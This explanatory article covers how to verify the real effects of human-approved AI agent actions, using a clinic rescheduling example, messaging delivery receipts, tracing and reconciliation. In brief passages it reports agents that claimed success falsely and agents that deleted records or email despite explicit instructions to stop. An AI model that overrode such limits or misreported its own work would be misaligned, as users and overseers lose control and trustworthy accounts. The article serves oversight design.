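# Monitoring the downstream effects of human-approved AI actions

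## From approval to outcome: the steps and where they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it by operating other software. Businesses and public services use agents to answer customers, update records and move bookings. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many organisations make the agent ask a person for approval first. Monitoring the downstream effects of approved actions means checking afterwards whether the record changed, whether the message about it arrived, and whether anything changed that nobody had asked for.

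The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. A tool call usually consists of a function's name and its input values. Some tool calls only read data, while others have side effects, which are lasting changes in the world, requested or not, such as a new row in a database or a text on someone's phone. At an approval checkpoint, a person must accept a proposed action before the agent may carry it out.

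### How products pause for approval

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises its customers to sort an agent's actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. Under *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is aware of them (the "notify" tier), and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Not every action goes to a person because, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, reviewers who see every action start to rubber-stamp them. That document also puts external communications in the higher-risk group, along with financial transactions and data deletion.

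The pause works much the same way across products. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only when the call's contents meet a condition. When the model calls that tool, the library checks for a stored decision. If there is none, it holds the call and gives the application a list of pending requests and a saved copy of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the application resumes the same run from the saved copy, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains. The wait can be long, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how to keep the saved run in a database and resume it later. It also describes a setting that extends one approval to every later call of the same tool in that run.

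LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, saves its state when it pauses for review and waits indefinitely. In LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it or write a response. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the whole step that contained the pause, so any side effect placed before the pause happens again. LangChain tells developers to put side effects after the pause.

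An approved tool returns whatever its developer decided it should return. In OpenAI's own example, the function for cancelling orders only returns the sentence "Cancelled order 123". A real developer would add code that cancels the order, but the success message would still be text written in advance, and the model would compose its closing report from it. AWS's guidance adds a log of each decision, with the reviewer's identity, rationale and the time. That log is a good record of who agreed to what, but it doesn't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a message reached a patient's phone.

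### An appointment moves from Tuesday to Monday

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to manage its diary. A doctor will be away on Tuesday, so the agent proposes moving one patient's appointment to Monday afternoon and texting the patient about it. A coordinator reviews the proposal. It names the right patient, the Monday slot is free, and the patient has said any day that week will do, so she rightly approves it.

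The tool changes the booking and sends the text to a message provider, a company that passes texts on to the phone networks. The provider replies that it has accepted the request. The tool returns "Appointment moved, patient notified", and the agent reports that the job is done. But the text never reaches the patient's phone, so the patient misses the new appointment on Monday and comes at the old time on Tuesday, when the doctor isn't there.

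Seven stages lie between the agent's proposal and a patient who knows about Monday, and nobody in the story can see all of them.

| Stage | What happens at the clinic | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent asks to move the booking and text the patient | The coordinator, on the approval screen |
| Approved | The coordinator accepts | The coordinator, and anyone who reads the approval log |
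| Dispatched | The tool sends requests to the booking system and the message provider | Whoever runs the agent, in the tool's logs |
| Accepted | Both services reply that they have taken the request | The agent, if the tool passes the replies on |
| Carried out | The booking system moves the appointment; the provider hands the text to a phone network | Clinic staff for the booking, the provider for the text |
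| Delivered | The text reaches the patient's phone | The phone network, often the provider, and the clinic only if it collects the provider's delivery receipts |
| Noticed | The patient reads the text | The patient, and the clinic if the patient replies |

The booking is finished once the booking system has carried it out. The text has two stages still to go, and unless somebody has built something to follow it, the coordinator's view ended at "approved". The word that does the damage is "accepted". Acceptance is a service's statement that it has taken a request, and it leaves open whether the service will fulfil it. (Delivery receipts come later and mean different things on different channels.)

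Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, represent a tool call as (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action, *r* is the response the agent receives, and *S* and *S′* are the true states of the world before and after the call. A tool is atomic if *r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*), meaning the response accurately describes the change. At the clinic, *r* is "Appointment moved, patient notified", but in *S′* the appointment has moved and the patient has received no text. Mansoor and colleagues call the path by which an action changes the world the effect channel, and the path by which the agent hears about it the response channel. They argue that most agent software reads the response channel and assumes the effect channel worked.

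The lost text is a silent failure, meaning a failure that shows no error to anyone who would act on it. Researchers don't all define the term the same way. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses it only for calls that look successful but return information too incomplete or ambiguous for the task, without adequately disclosing the limitation. That definition concerns what the agent learns. The broader definition is more useful here because the clinic's problem is a change in the world that didn't happen.

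Agents are much worse at catching quiet failures than loud ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools used by six models. The agents recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool gave an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the correct form. Even the lower figure slightly overstates their ability to detect faults, since they also reported problems that didn't exist at a rate of 26.8%. The clinic's agent has even less evidence of a problem than agents given a wrong value, because the provider's reply was true.

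The coordinator can't rely on the agent's closing message either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls false success, where an agent claims to have finished but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. Across 9,876 recorded runs of a customer-service benchmark, false success made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. It made up 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. That gap suggests that independent checking helps a great deal, although, as Advani acknowledges, one domain is weak evidence for the cause. Checking the database would expose the failures he studied, but not the clinic's, because the clinic's database is correct.

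### Five departures from the approved outcome

The approved outcome is the set of changes the coordinator agreed to: the appointment on Monday, one text about it, and nothing else. The actual outcome is the set of changes the execution left behind. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called EffectMatch for comparing the two. The paper opens with stale approvals, hidden extra effects and uncertain completion, and also includes requested changes that are missing or have different values. Any of these five departures could have happened at the clinic.

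**Stale approval.** An approval can be right when given but wrong by the time the tool runs. For example, the coordinator approves on Friday evening and the tool runs on Saturday, but in between the patient leaves a voicemail saying that Monday no longer works. Longer waits make this more likely, and Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives "months or years" as the typical wait for one of its approval functions. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before the tool changes anything. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that neither LangChain's approval component nor OpenHands, a kit for building coding agents, automatically rereads the approval policy or outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's SDK ties each decision to one call and its arguments, which guards against a swapped request but wouldn't catch the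 voicemail, because the request stays the same.

**Missing effect.** In the original story, the booking moves but the text doesn't arrive. This also happens without AI. Pingoru's *Patients Know Best* (2026) reproduces a notice that Patients Know Best, a patient-record service, posted on 2 November 2026. According to the notice, patients at organisations on its EU and education systems had received no emails about new, changed or cancelled appointments since 22 October. The service had still recorded the appointments correctly, and patients could see them when they logged in, so a check of the appointment records alone would have found nothing wrong for eleven days.

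An action can do what was approved and also have an **extra effect**. Suppose the booking moves and the text arrives, but the booking system also has a rule for emptied slots and sends its own message saying "We have cancelled your Tuesday appointment." The patient reads that message last and stays at home on Monday. Owen, in *GP practice apologises after computer glitch sends patients phantom appointments*, reports something similar at a practice in south Wales, where entries added to the daybook as reminders for doctors also triggered texts telling patients that they had an appointment. One patient arrived at 6pm on a Friday for a visit that didn't exist. Extra effects are easy to miss because people naturally check the thing they asked for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a database trigger, a rule that makes the database write something further whenever a certain record changes.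 Reading the record back confirms the requested change but doesn't show the addition.

**Partial or altered effect.** The appointment may move to Monday while the interpreter booked with it stays on Tuesday, or the text may arrive with the wrong hour. Checking only that a Monday booking exists or that a text was sent would miss these errors. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a compound action can apply some of its effects and still return the standard web code for success.

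**Uncertain completion.** The tool sends the booking system a request to move the appointment and times out before getting a reply. The request may have been lost, or the booking system may have moved the appointment and only the reply was lost. Retrying could take a second slot or send a second text, but not retrying could leave the patient booked for Tuesday, when the doctor is away. Checking the booking doesn't always settle the question, because many systems keep several copies of their data, and a read right after a change can return the old version from a copy that hasn't been updated. The outcome may be exactly what the coordinator approved, but there is no evidence yet to confirm it.

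### Bad approvals and disobedient agents

All five of these failures can happen even when the coordinator is careful and the agent follows its rules. If she had approved the move for the wrong patient, that would be a bad approval, and the remedy would be a better review. AWS, for instance, wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences along with the proposed action. If the agent had removed another patient from the Monday slot without asking, it would have exceeded its permission, and the remedy would be a tighter limit on what it can change. Neither remedy would ensure that a text message is delivered.

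A mistaken approval is harder to distinguish from an altered effect when the reviewer didn't see what ran. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level arguments. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products, all for vulnerabilities that have since been fixed. In twelve, the approval didn't cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In one, the product had shown the user a command without its hidden arguments. If the coordinator's screen shows 3pm but the call contains 5pm, it is sensible to treat her approval as sound and the effect as altered, and blaming her would not fix the problem.

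### Approved operations, unapproved outcomes

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay that Tech Policy Press published in June, Huang (2026) argues that no major governance framework connects the tasks people request, the operations systems permit, and the outcomes where harm appears. People describe a task in ordinary language, but systems grant permission for one operation at a time, such as running a command or accessing a database. An approval record could contain "forty-seven green lights" without showing what the approved operations led to.

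Huang's cases are weaker than the argument they are meant to support, because the agents in them overrode instructions. An agent from the software company Replit deleted 1,206 executive records although the user had written his limits in capital letters, and another agent kept deleting a researcher's email after she had repeatedly told it to stop. A hard limit might have prevented much of the damage. The clinic example supports Huang's argument more clearly, because the agent follows instructions and carries out a single, correctly approved operation, and the patient still misses the visit.

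Longer chains of actions make the problem worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that take many small, low-stakes actions whose combined consequences can be severe. It says that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends combining approval checkpoints with live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

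Huang would rather have people approve the desired end state first, and cites a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify its outcome automatically. At the clinic, the coordinator could approve "the patient knows about Monday" instead of "move the booking and send a text". That would give everyone a proper standard to check against, but the text would still vanish, and someone or something would still have to do the checking. Software can confirm the new booking but can't confirm that the patient has read a text, so under the framework's rule the clinic couldn't delegate the task at all. A clinic that wants the agent's help anyway has to decide what weaker evidence it will accept.

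## Notifications that are accepted but never arrive

Most of that weaker evidence is signals from the companies that carry the message. The first signal is nearly always an acceptance, usually sent within seconds. Later signals depend on the channel, and sometimes there are none.

### What each channel can confirm

Email servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The receiving server replies to each message with a numeric code, which is 250 if it accepts the message. Under RFC 5321, the 2008 standard for SMTP, it is then responsible for delivering the message, passing it on or reporting the failure. An agent often gets weaker confirmation than this, because it submits the email to a provider through a web request, and the provider may reply as soon as the email is in its own queue, before it has contacted the recipient's server.

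A server that gives up on an email it has accepted should send back a bounce report. RFC 3464 defines a machine-readable format for these reports, with a field that distinguishes, for example, a failed delivery from a delayed one. A report about a mailbox that doesn't exist may arrive within seconds. If the recipient's server is unreachable, the report can take most of a week, because RFC 5321 advises servers to keep trying for at least four or five days. An email sent on Friday about a Monday appointment could therefore bounce on Wednesday. The bounce goes to the return address on the email, and if that is a "no-reply" mailbox that nobody opens, nobody learns of the failure even though every mail server worked correctly.

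If an email doesn't bounce, it has probably reached a mailbox, but it may be in the spam folder. Under RFC 8098, the recipient's mail program can send a read receipt to report that it has displayed the message, but only if the program supports receipts and the recipient hasn't refused to send them. A missing receipt is therefore very weak evidence that nobody read the email. Some senders instead count how often a tiny hidden image in the email loads. This count can miss emails that were read, and it can include emails that nobody opened, because Apple's Mail app can load such images in the background.

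A text goes from the message provider to a phone network, which stores it until the phone is reachable or the text expires. Providers usually distinguish "sent", meaning that a network has taken the text, from "delivered", meaning that a network has reported delivery. The delivery receipt may come within seconds if the phone is on, or hours or days later if it is off. Some networks confirm that the phone received the text, some confirm only an earlier step, and some return no receipt. An ordinary text has no read receipt, so the clinic learns that the patient has seen it only if the patient replies or turns up.

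Even the provider can find a missing receipt hard to interpret. Twilio, a large message provider, published the incident notice *A Subset of RCS Message Delivery Receipts are Failing* (2025) about RCS, a newer form of texting. The company first told customers that it was failing to receive some delivery reports, so messages that had reached people's devices appeared in its logs as "sent" or "delivery unknown". It later concluded that the reports had been working correctly and the logs were right, which didn't support its earlier claim that the messages had arrived.

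Push notifications are short alerts that apps and websites show on a device. The sender's server passes the alert to a push service, often one run by Apple or Google, which forwards it to the device. Under RFC 8030, the standard for push notifications on the web, the push service returns code 201 when it accepts an alert. The sender sets how long the service may keep an alert for an offline device. If that time is zero, an offline device never gets the alert. The sender can also request a receipt once the device's software has acknowledged the alert, but some push services may not offer this. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that a person looked at the screen. To learn that, the sender usually needs the app to report when the person opens the alert.

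The first response to a webhook is an HTTP status code. Mambu's *Troubleshoot Failed Notification Sending*, a guide from a banking software company, treats any code from 200 to 299 as success and everything else as failure. That range includes 202, which RFC 9110, the standard for HTTP, defines as accepted for processing but not finished. Even a 200 may mean only that the receiving system has queued the request, since many receivers answer quickly and do the work later. HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work is finished, so the two organisations have to build that signal themselves, for example as another webhook in the opposite direction, and they decide how late it comes.

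Like the clinic's booking request, a notification request may succeed even though the reply is lost, leaving the sender unsure whether it worked, according to Telebugs' *Notification Delivery Failures*, part of the manual for a software error tracker.

### Why nothing comes back

Some notifications fail before they leave the sender's system. Mambu lists causes such as a channel that someone has switched off, a provider password that no longer works, and a customer profile with no phone number. The software logs each of these as a failed notification with a reason, so anyone who opens the log can find it. But the log only shows notifications that the software created, so if nobody set up a message for rescheduled appointments, the log has no entry for the missing message.

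The stored reason can also be wrong. Mambu describes a case in which a firewall, the filter in front of the destination's server, blocks a webhook and returns a web page instead of a normal response. Mambu's software then fails to save that page in its database and records a database error, which hides the original rejection. The receiving application may have no record of the request, because the firewall stopped it first. Someone would have to check the firewall's log for the exact time of the failure to find the cause.

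A malformed address is easy to catch, and Mambu tells its customers to include the country code in phone numbers. A correctly written number that is out of date passes that check. If the network has reassigned the number, the text reaches someone else, the receipt correctly reports delivery, and the patient still doesn't know about Monday. No delivery signal can reveal this error, because the message reached the number on the request. The clinic would have to confirm the number with the patient some other way.

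Email providers also keep suppression lists of addresses they won't send to because earlier emails bounced or the recipient complained or unsubscribed. This protects the sender's reputation with mail servers, which suffers when a sender keeps emailing dead addresses or unwilling recipients. But a temporary fault at the recipient's end can put a working address on the list, and a provider may keep accepting requests for that address and discarding them. Push services have a similar problem with expired subscriptions. Telebugs sensibly removes these instead of retrying them, but a person who believes they are still subscribed then stops receiving notifications.

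Spam filters can also block a notification without the sender finding out. A receiving server may accept an email, then decide it is spam and delete it or file it where the recipient never looks. The server often deliberately sends no bounce, because spammers forge return addresses and the bounce would go to a stranger. As a result, an honest sender whose email looks suspicious often doesn't get a bounce either.

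Then there are queues. A notification can wait in one for hours because the provider is down, or for good because nobody is looking after it. Telebugs tries a temporarily failing delivery up to ten times, with longer and longer waits. When it gives up, it shows administrators a banner with the number of failed jobs and the age of the oldest. That makes the failure visible to an administrator who logs in. (Telebugs doesn't email anyone about failed email, since that message could fail too.)

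The last cause is software recording a message as sent before sending it. If the software crashes between those two steps, its records show a message that it never sent. Agents are prone to a version of this problem, because an agent's transcript contains the full text of the reply before anything has tried to deliver it.

### Replies that existed only in OpenClaw's transcript

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that people talk to through chat apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack. *Phantom Delivery*, a blog post about two of its bug reports, describes WhatsApp groups in which the agent's emoji reactions arrived but its text replies did not. According to the post, OpenClaw handled reactions and texts through different code, so a working reaction did not show that texts would arrive. The transcript showed the replies as though people had received them, because it recorded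 each one as soon as the model produced it, before the separate step of sending it.

In the post's other case, one agent asked another to post a message in a group. The second agent treated the request as chatter between agents and returned a code word meaning that no reply was needed, so OpenClaw sent nothing, and the first agent had no way of knowing. The message went out when the request was worded more forcefully. The blogger takes this as proof that the connection worked and the second agent's decision was at fault. That is plausible, but the evidence is a bug report that the blogger was retelling.

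The blog post is a secondhand account, so the project's own documents are better evidence. OpenClaw's *message lifecycle refactor*, a plan for rebuilding how the software handles messages, sets out this sequence for Telegram:

1. OpenClaw confirms to Telegram that it has taken the user's message.
2. The agent finishes its reply.
3. OpenClaw restarts before it has managed to send the reply.
4. The reply is lost.

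After the first step, Telegram no longer needs to resend the user's message, so nothing prompts OpenClaw to produce a second reply. In a later version of the plan, OpenClaw calls this the gap that "forced the redesign". In the new design, OpenClaw records that it intends to send a message before it contacts the chat app, then stores the app's receipt. A crash can still happen after the app accepts the message but before OpenClaw stores the receipt. The plan labels that state separately because OpenClaw can't know whether the app accepted the message.

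The same plan distinguishes between several things that developers loosely call an acknowledgement. The first is telling the chat app that a message has arrived, which some apps require before any work has started. The second is moving a bookmark forward so that the same message isn't fetched twice. The third is having stored enough to recognise the message if it comes again. Read marks and typing indicators are separate from these, and the plan never treats them as evidence that the work is safe.

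In *The Message That Got Blue Ticks But Never Arrived*, Wu Long describes a user's WhatsApp message that showed as delivered and read, though the OpenClaw agent never received it. Long writes that users had reported the problem at least five times, and that an automatic process closed each report for inactivity without a fix. This is a secondhand account, but if it is right, even a message marked "read" may not have reached its intended recipient.

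OpenClaw's *mention gating and history* documents a failure that users could easily mistake for a fault in the chat app. The group sees the typing indicator and then nothing, while the log records a completed run with zero replies. This can happen under an optional setting that requires the agent to call a sending tool to make its answer public. Some weaker models write the answer but don't call the tool, so the text stays private. OpenClaw now asks the model once more to send a substantive answer, and if that fails too, it posts a notice that it couldn't deliver the reply. It doesn't retry short notes.

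The project's release notes suggest that these failures were not isolated. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists fixes for failed sends that the command-line program reported as successes, queued replies that busy installations silently dropped, and message-route identifiers that the software mistook for delivery receipts. The list shows that the maintainers found false success in several separate parts of the code, though not how many people lost messages. Users reported similar problems. In March 2026, one wrote that sending an HTML file over WhatsApp delivered only its caption, with no error. Another reported that replies visible in the logs had disappeared from OpenClaw's web chat, though that may have been a display fault.

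OpenClaw's newer wording is more careful. *Delivery failures* describes a command that returns a failed message to the queue and warns that the command's success means "queued for recovery, not delivered".

### The queue that nobody watched

Lost medical orders can do serious harm, unlike most lost chat replies. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), documents thousands of lost orders in a case that did not involve AI. The VA, which runs hospitals for military veterans, had started using a new patient-record system from Cerner at its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020.

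Clinicians picked a location from a drop-down menu when they ordered an X-ray or a follow-up visit. The menu offered every location, including ones the software had not matched to that type of order. If a clinician picked one of those, the software showed the order as successfully entered but put it in a holding list called the unknown queue, and the intended department never received it. Staff at the VA medical centre didn't know the queue existed and couldn't see what was in it.

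Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders failed to reach the right place, 8,531 of them for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA's deputy secretary objected to counting the radiology orders as unfilled. The inspectors counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one, but noted that some staff could find those orders in another part of the system. Even without the radiology orders, 2,512 is a large number for one medical centre to lose in about eight months.

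VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 cases of harm, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor, meaning no injury and no need for more care. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was admitted to hospital. The inspectors relied on VA's own harm assessments and did not check the data independently. The rate of harm among the reviewed orders cannot be applied to all 11,000.

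The deputy secretary also argued that orders go unfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. The clinicians did pick the wrong menu entry, but the software had offered that entry and then showed them a success message. VA's older system would have alerted them and refused to accept a signature. In the cases the inspectors describe, the decision to order care was sound, much like the coordinator's approval at the clinic.

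The first warnings came from patients, who asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and from a radiology technician, who reported missing orders four days after the launch. The company found more than 2,000 of them the next day. The software didn't alert clinicians who chose an unmatched location until February 2022, and VA couldn't list the queue's contents itself until March 2022. Finding the queue didn't solve the problem. On 23 June 2022 the head of the records programme told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 when they checked that morning.

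### How small losses add up

A message can get lost even if every system on its route works well. Suppose a notice passes through four handoffs: from the agent's tool to the organisation's message queue, from the queue to a provider, from the provider to a phone network, and from the network to the phone. If each handoff succeeds 99.5% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that a notice gets through all four is

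0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.980

About 200 of 10,000 notices would not arrive. The team in charge of each handoff would see only about 50 failures, or fewer if its logs count every accepted notice as a success.

Independence here means one failure makes no other failure more or less likely. Real failures usually share causes, so they come in clusters. An expired password stops every text until someone replaces it. Mambu advises customers who see many recent text failures to check first whether somebody changed the provider's settings around that time. At VA, if the software couldn't match a location to a type of order, it would misdirect every order of that type sent there. Failures also cluster around people, since a patient with an outdated phone number misses every reminder. One VA patient had 29 orders in the unknown queue.

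Clustering makes the losses harder to find with spot checks. Suppose the 10,000 notices go out at 100 a day for 100 days. If the 200 losses are independent, about two notices are lost each day, and a person who follows up 20 notices from one randomly chosen day has roughly a 33% chance of finding at least one loss. If an outage instead causes every notice to be lost on two days and none are lost on the other 98, the same check has only a 2% chance. Following up one notice from each of 20 different days would raise that to about 36% for the same amount of work.

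The 99.5% in this example is made up, and there is no good figure to replace it. Reliably measuring how often agents' notifications silently fail would require comparing what the agents reported with what recipients received, across many real deployments. The closest published number comes from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks, or about 17%. Those runs came from datasets focused on software security, and the failures were security problems that standard checks had missed, so the 17% does not estimate the share of an agent's texts that will never arrive.

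## Tracing an approved action through to its effects

The agent's software, the clinic's diary and the message provider each hold part of the record of an approved action. The parts are much easier to connect if the software saves a shared identifier at each step than if somebody has to match times and phone numbers afterwards.

### A record that starts with the approval

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that join the user's request, the tool calls, the human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. Rules for vehicle software already require this kind of record, but the paper found no equivalent for agents in power grids, robotics or communication networks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, covers the tool call in more detail, recommending a record of the tool, the format of its inputs, the values the agent passed,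 the result, and whatever later used that result. Neither list covers the clinic's delivery receipt, because it arrives after the tool has returned.

Suppose the coordinator approves the move on Thursday at 10:02. By that afternoon, a usable record would look like this:

| Field | Entry at the clinic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and time | Coordinator, staff number 114, Thursday 10:02 | Approval screen |
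| Exact content approved | Patient 2087: move Tuesday 10:00 to Monday 15:00 and send one text (full wording saved) | Approval screen |
| Execution identifier | run-5531 | Software that runs the tool |
| Tool call | call-19: patient 2087, Monday 15:00; returned "Appointment moved, patient notified" | Software that runs the tool |
| Provider's message number | SM-88412 | Provider's acceptance |
| Delivery events | "Sent", Thursday 10:02; nothing since | Provider's later reports |
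| Final outcome | Booking confirmed; text uncertain at 14:00 | Reconciliation |

Saving both the approved content and the call makes differences easy to spot, such as 3pm on the screen and 5pm in the call. Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer* proposes giving each approved action a signed, short-lived token that fixes the action, its parameters, the agent, the time limit and the policy version. Deloitte gives no test results, but all five are worth saving with the approval. The time limit, for example, would show whether a tool had run after its approval expired.

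The record needs an execution identifier as well as the patient's number because the same patient can have two changes in a week, and some products let one approval cover many later calls. If a retry produces a second message number for the same execution, the record needs both message numbers.

The agent shouldn't write this record itself, because its account of what it did may be wrong. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents an open-source research assistant in which software separate from the agent adds one line to a log for every tool call and never changes earlier lines.

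### Traces and spans

Developers already use traces to follow one request through several programs. Ordinary logs are not enough because, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains, a log entry is a timestamped message that usually lacks context, such as which request it belongs to. A trace supplies that context by linking the records of one action across systems. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and tools for these records.

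A trace consists of spans, each recording one timed step. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also has the identifiers of the whole trace and of its parent, the step that started it. The clinic's trace might begin with a span for the agent's run, which would have a child span for the tool call. The tool call's span would have two children, one for the booking request and one for the text request.

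All of these spans end up in the same trace only if each program passes the trace's identifier to the next. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the organisation that sets web standards, defines how programs do this over HTTP. The caller adds a header named `traceparent` to its request, as in this example from the standard:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The 00 is the version. The next 32 characters identify the trace, and the 16 after that identify the caller's span. The final 01 means the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. When the receiving service sends another request, it keeps the trace identifier and replaces the caller's span identifier with its own. Anyone who collects the spans can then rebuild the whole tree.

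Even a complete trace can show no errors when the outcome is wrong. A span's status can be "Error", "Ok" or the default, "Unset", and OpenTelemetry defines "Unset" as meaning that the operation finished without an error. The clinic's text didn't arrive, but the request to the message provider finished without an error, so its span looks the same as the span for a text that arrived.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

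OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions, agreed names for the fields in a span, so that one company's software can read another's traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool. It recommends saving the tool's name and the call's identifier, but makes the arguments and result optional because they may be sensitive. By default, the clinic's trace would contain "call-19" but not the patient or the hour.

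The conventions also have no standard place to record the approval. The operations in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool, but not asking a person for approval. The newer list in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) adds planning and workflows but not approval. For now, developers have to add the approval's identifier as a custom field.

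The names in OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one release renamed the field for the model's provider and a later one changed how to name tool spans. After an upgrade, a saved alert that looks for an old name would find nothing and raise no error. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now points to a separate repository for the AI conventions. Wang, whose employer sells software for monitoring AI systems, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. A team can still reasonably use them if it pins the version and tests its searches after every upgrade.

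### Where traces break

Traces often break at queues. A booking system may put outgoing texts in a queue for a separate program to send. The `traceparent` header belongs to a web request, so it doesn't follow a text into the queue unless the first program stores it with the message. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* tells developers to attach this information to every message, but doesn't yet specify exactly how. Batches also break the trace, because a span can have only one parent and a program may send 100 queued texts at once. OpenTelemetry therefore defaults to span links, which are references from one span to another, even in a different trace.

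AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* lists tracing that stops at application or queue boundaries as a common fault in agent systems. AWS describes five levels of maturity, and traces follow every path, including queued messages, only from the fourth level. A clinic that has just started using an agent shouldn't assume that its traces are this complete.

Actions are harder to trace through outside providers because the clinic can't change their software. A provider may ignore the header or start a new trace. W3C permits services to restart traces for privacy, and warns that an attacker could flood a public service with tracing work if it continues every incoming trace. Even if the provider continues the trace, its spans usually stay in its own storage. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) plans an update that would let services return trace information in their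 responses. That would help with the immediate reply, but not with the text's delivery, which happens later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which every system along the route adds a signed entry to a shared chain, but acknowledges that this can't always be enforced across different systems.

A delivery receipt arrives as a callback, a new web request from the provider to the clinic, perhaps hours after the original trace ended. It normally carries the provider's message number but not the clinic's trace identifier, so the clinic's tracing software records it as a new, unrelated trace.

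Database logic can run without producing a span. Suppose a database trigger adds the automatic cancellation message to a table of outgoing texts. The agent never called the trigger, and the span for the database request covers only the request. When another program later sends the message, it has no trace to continue. A developer who knows the trigger exists can fix this by passing the execution identifier to the database along with the change and making the trigger copy it into whatever it writes.

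Many organisations also have gaps because they choose to record only a sample of their traces, to save money. If the booking system and the clinic's tool each keep a random 1% and decide independently, both keep their part of the trace for only one request in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). W3C's final flag helps by letting one service's decision guide the next, but 99% of approvals would still have no trace. Organisations should therefore keep the record in the table for every approved action, even when the tracing software discards the trace.

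### Joining a delivery receipt to its approval

The provider's message number connects the two sides. When a callback arrives, the clinic's software can handle it in five steps:

1. Check that the callback really came from the provider, usually by verifying a signature.
2. Look up the message number, here SM-88412, to find the execution, run-5531.
3. Use the execution identifier to find the approval.
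4. Add the event to the record with two times, when the provider says it happened and when the clinic received it.
5. Add a span link to the original trace, if the clinic still has it.

Callbacks can arrive twice or out of order, so the software should keep every event and not let a late "sent" overwrite "delivered". A fast callback can also arrive before the clinic has saved the message number. The software should put it on a list of unmatched events and retry the match later, because discarding it would lose a genuine receipt.

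If the provider's acceptance gets lost, the clinic has no message number to look up. Some providers let the sender attach its own reference to a request, and they return it in their callbacks. If the clinic attaches run-5531, it can still match the text to that run.

### Events that should happen

Logs record events, so when a text doesn't arrive, the clinic has no entry to find and no error to set off an alarm. Somebody could search for texts without a "delivered" entry, but only with a list of the texts that should have one. At VA, no department could log an order it had never received. Comparing the orders clinicians had signed with those departments had received could have exposed the unknown queue within days.

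The remedy is for the software to save a list of expected events when the coordinator approves the action. Each entry includes the evidence that will confirm the event and a deadline. If a text never arrives, its entry becomes overdue, and a program can easily find it.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) tests a similar idea in a system called MATRIX, which ties each obligation to completion evidence that someone can check independently. The test cases compared MATRIX with an ordinary setup, and both started with the same plan from Phi-4, a small language model. The ordinary setup closed tasks because the agent claimed to have finished them, while MATRIX kept the remaining work open until it had valid receipts. Because the test cases were staged, they show that the rule works as designed, but not how many failures it would catch in a real workplace.

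Expected events are useful only if something compares them with what happened. Reconciliation is a regular comparison of this kind, and for approved actions it can work as follows:

1. At approval, the software saves the approval and its expected events in a single database transaction, so a crash can't save one without the other.
2. The software saves the execution identifier before it calls the tool.
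3. When the provider accepts the text, the software saves the message number but leaves the expected delivery open.
4. As delivery events arrive, the software closes the expectations they confirm and flags the ones they report as failed.
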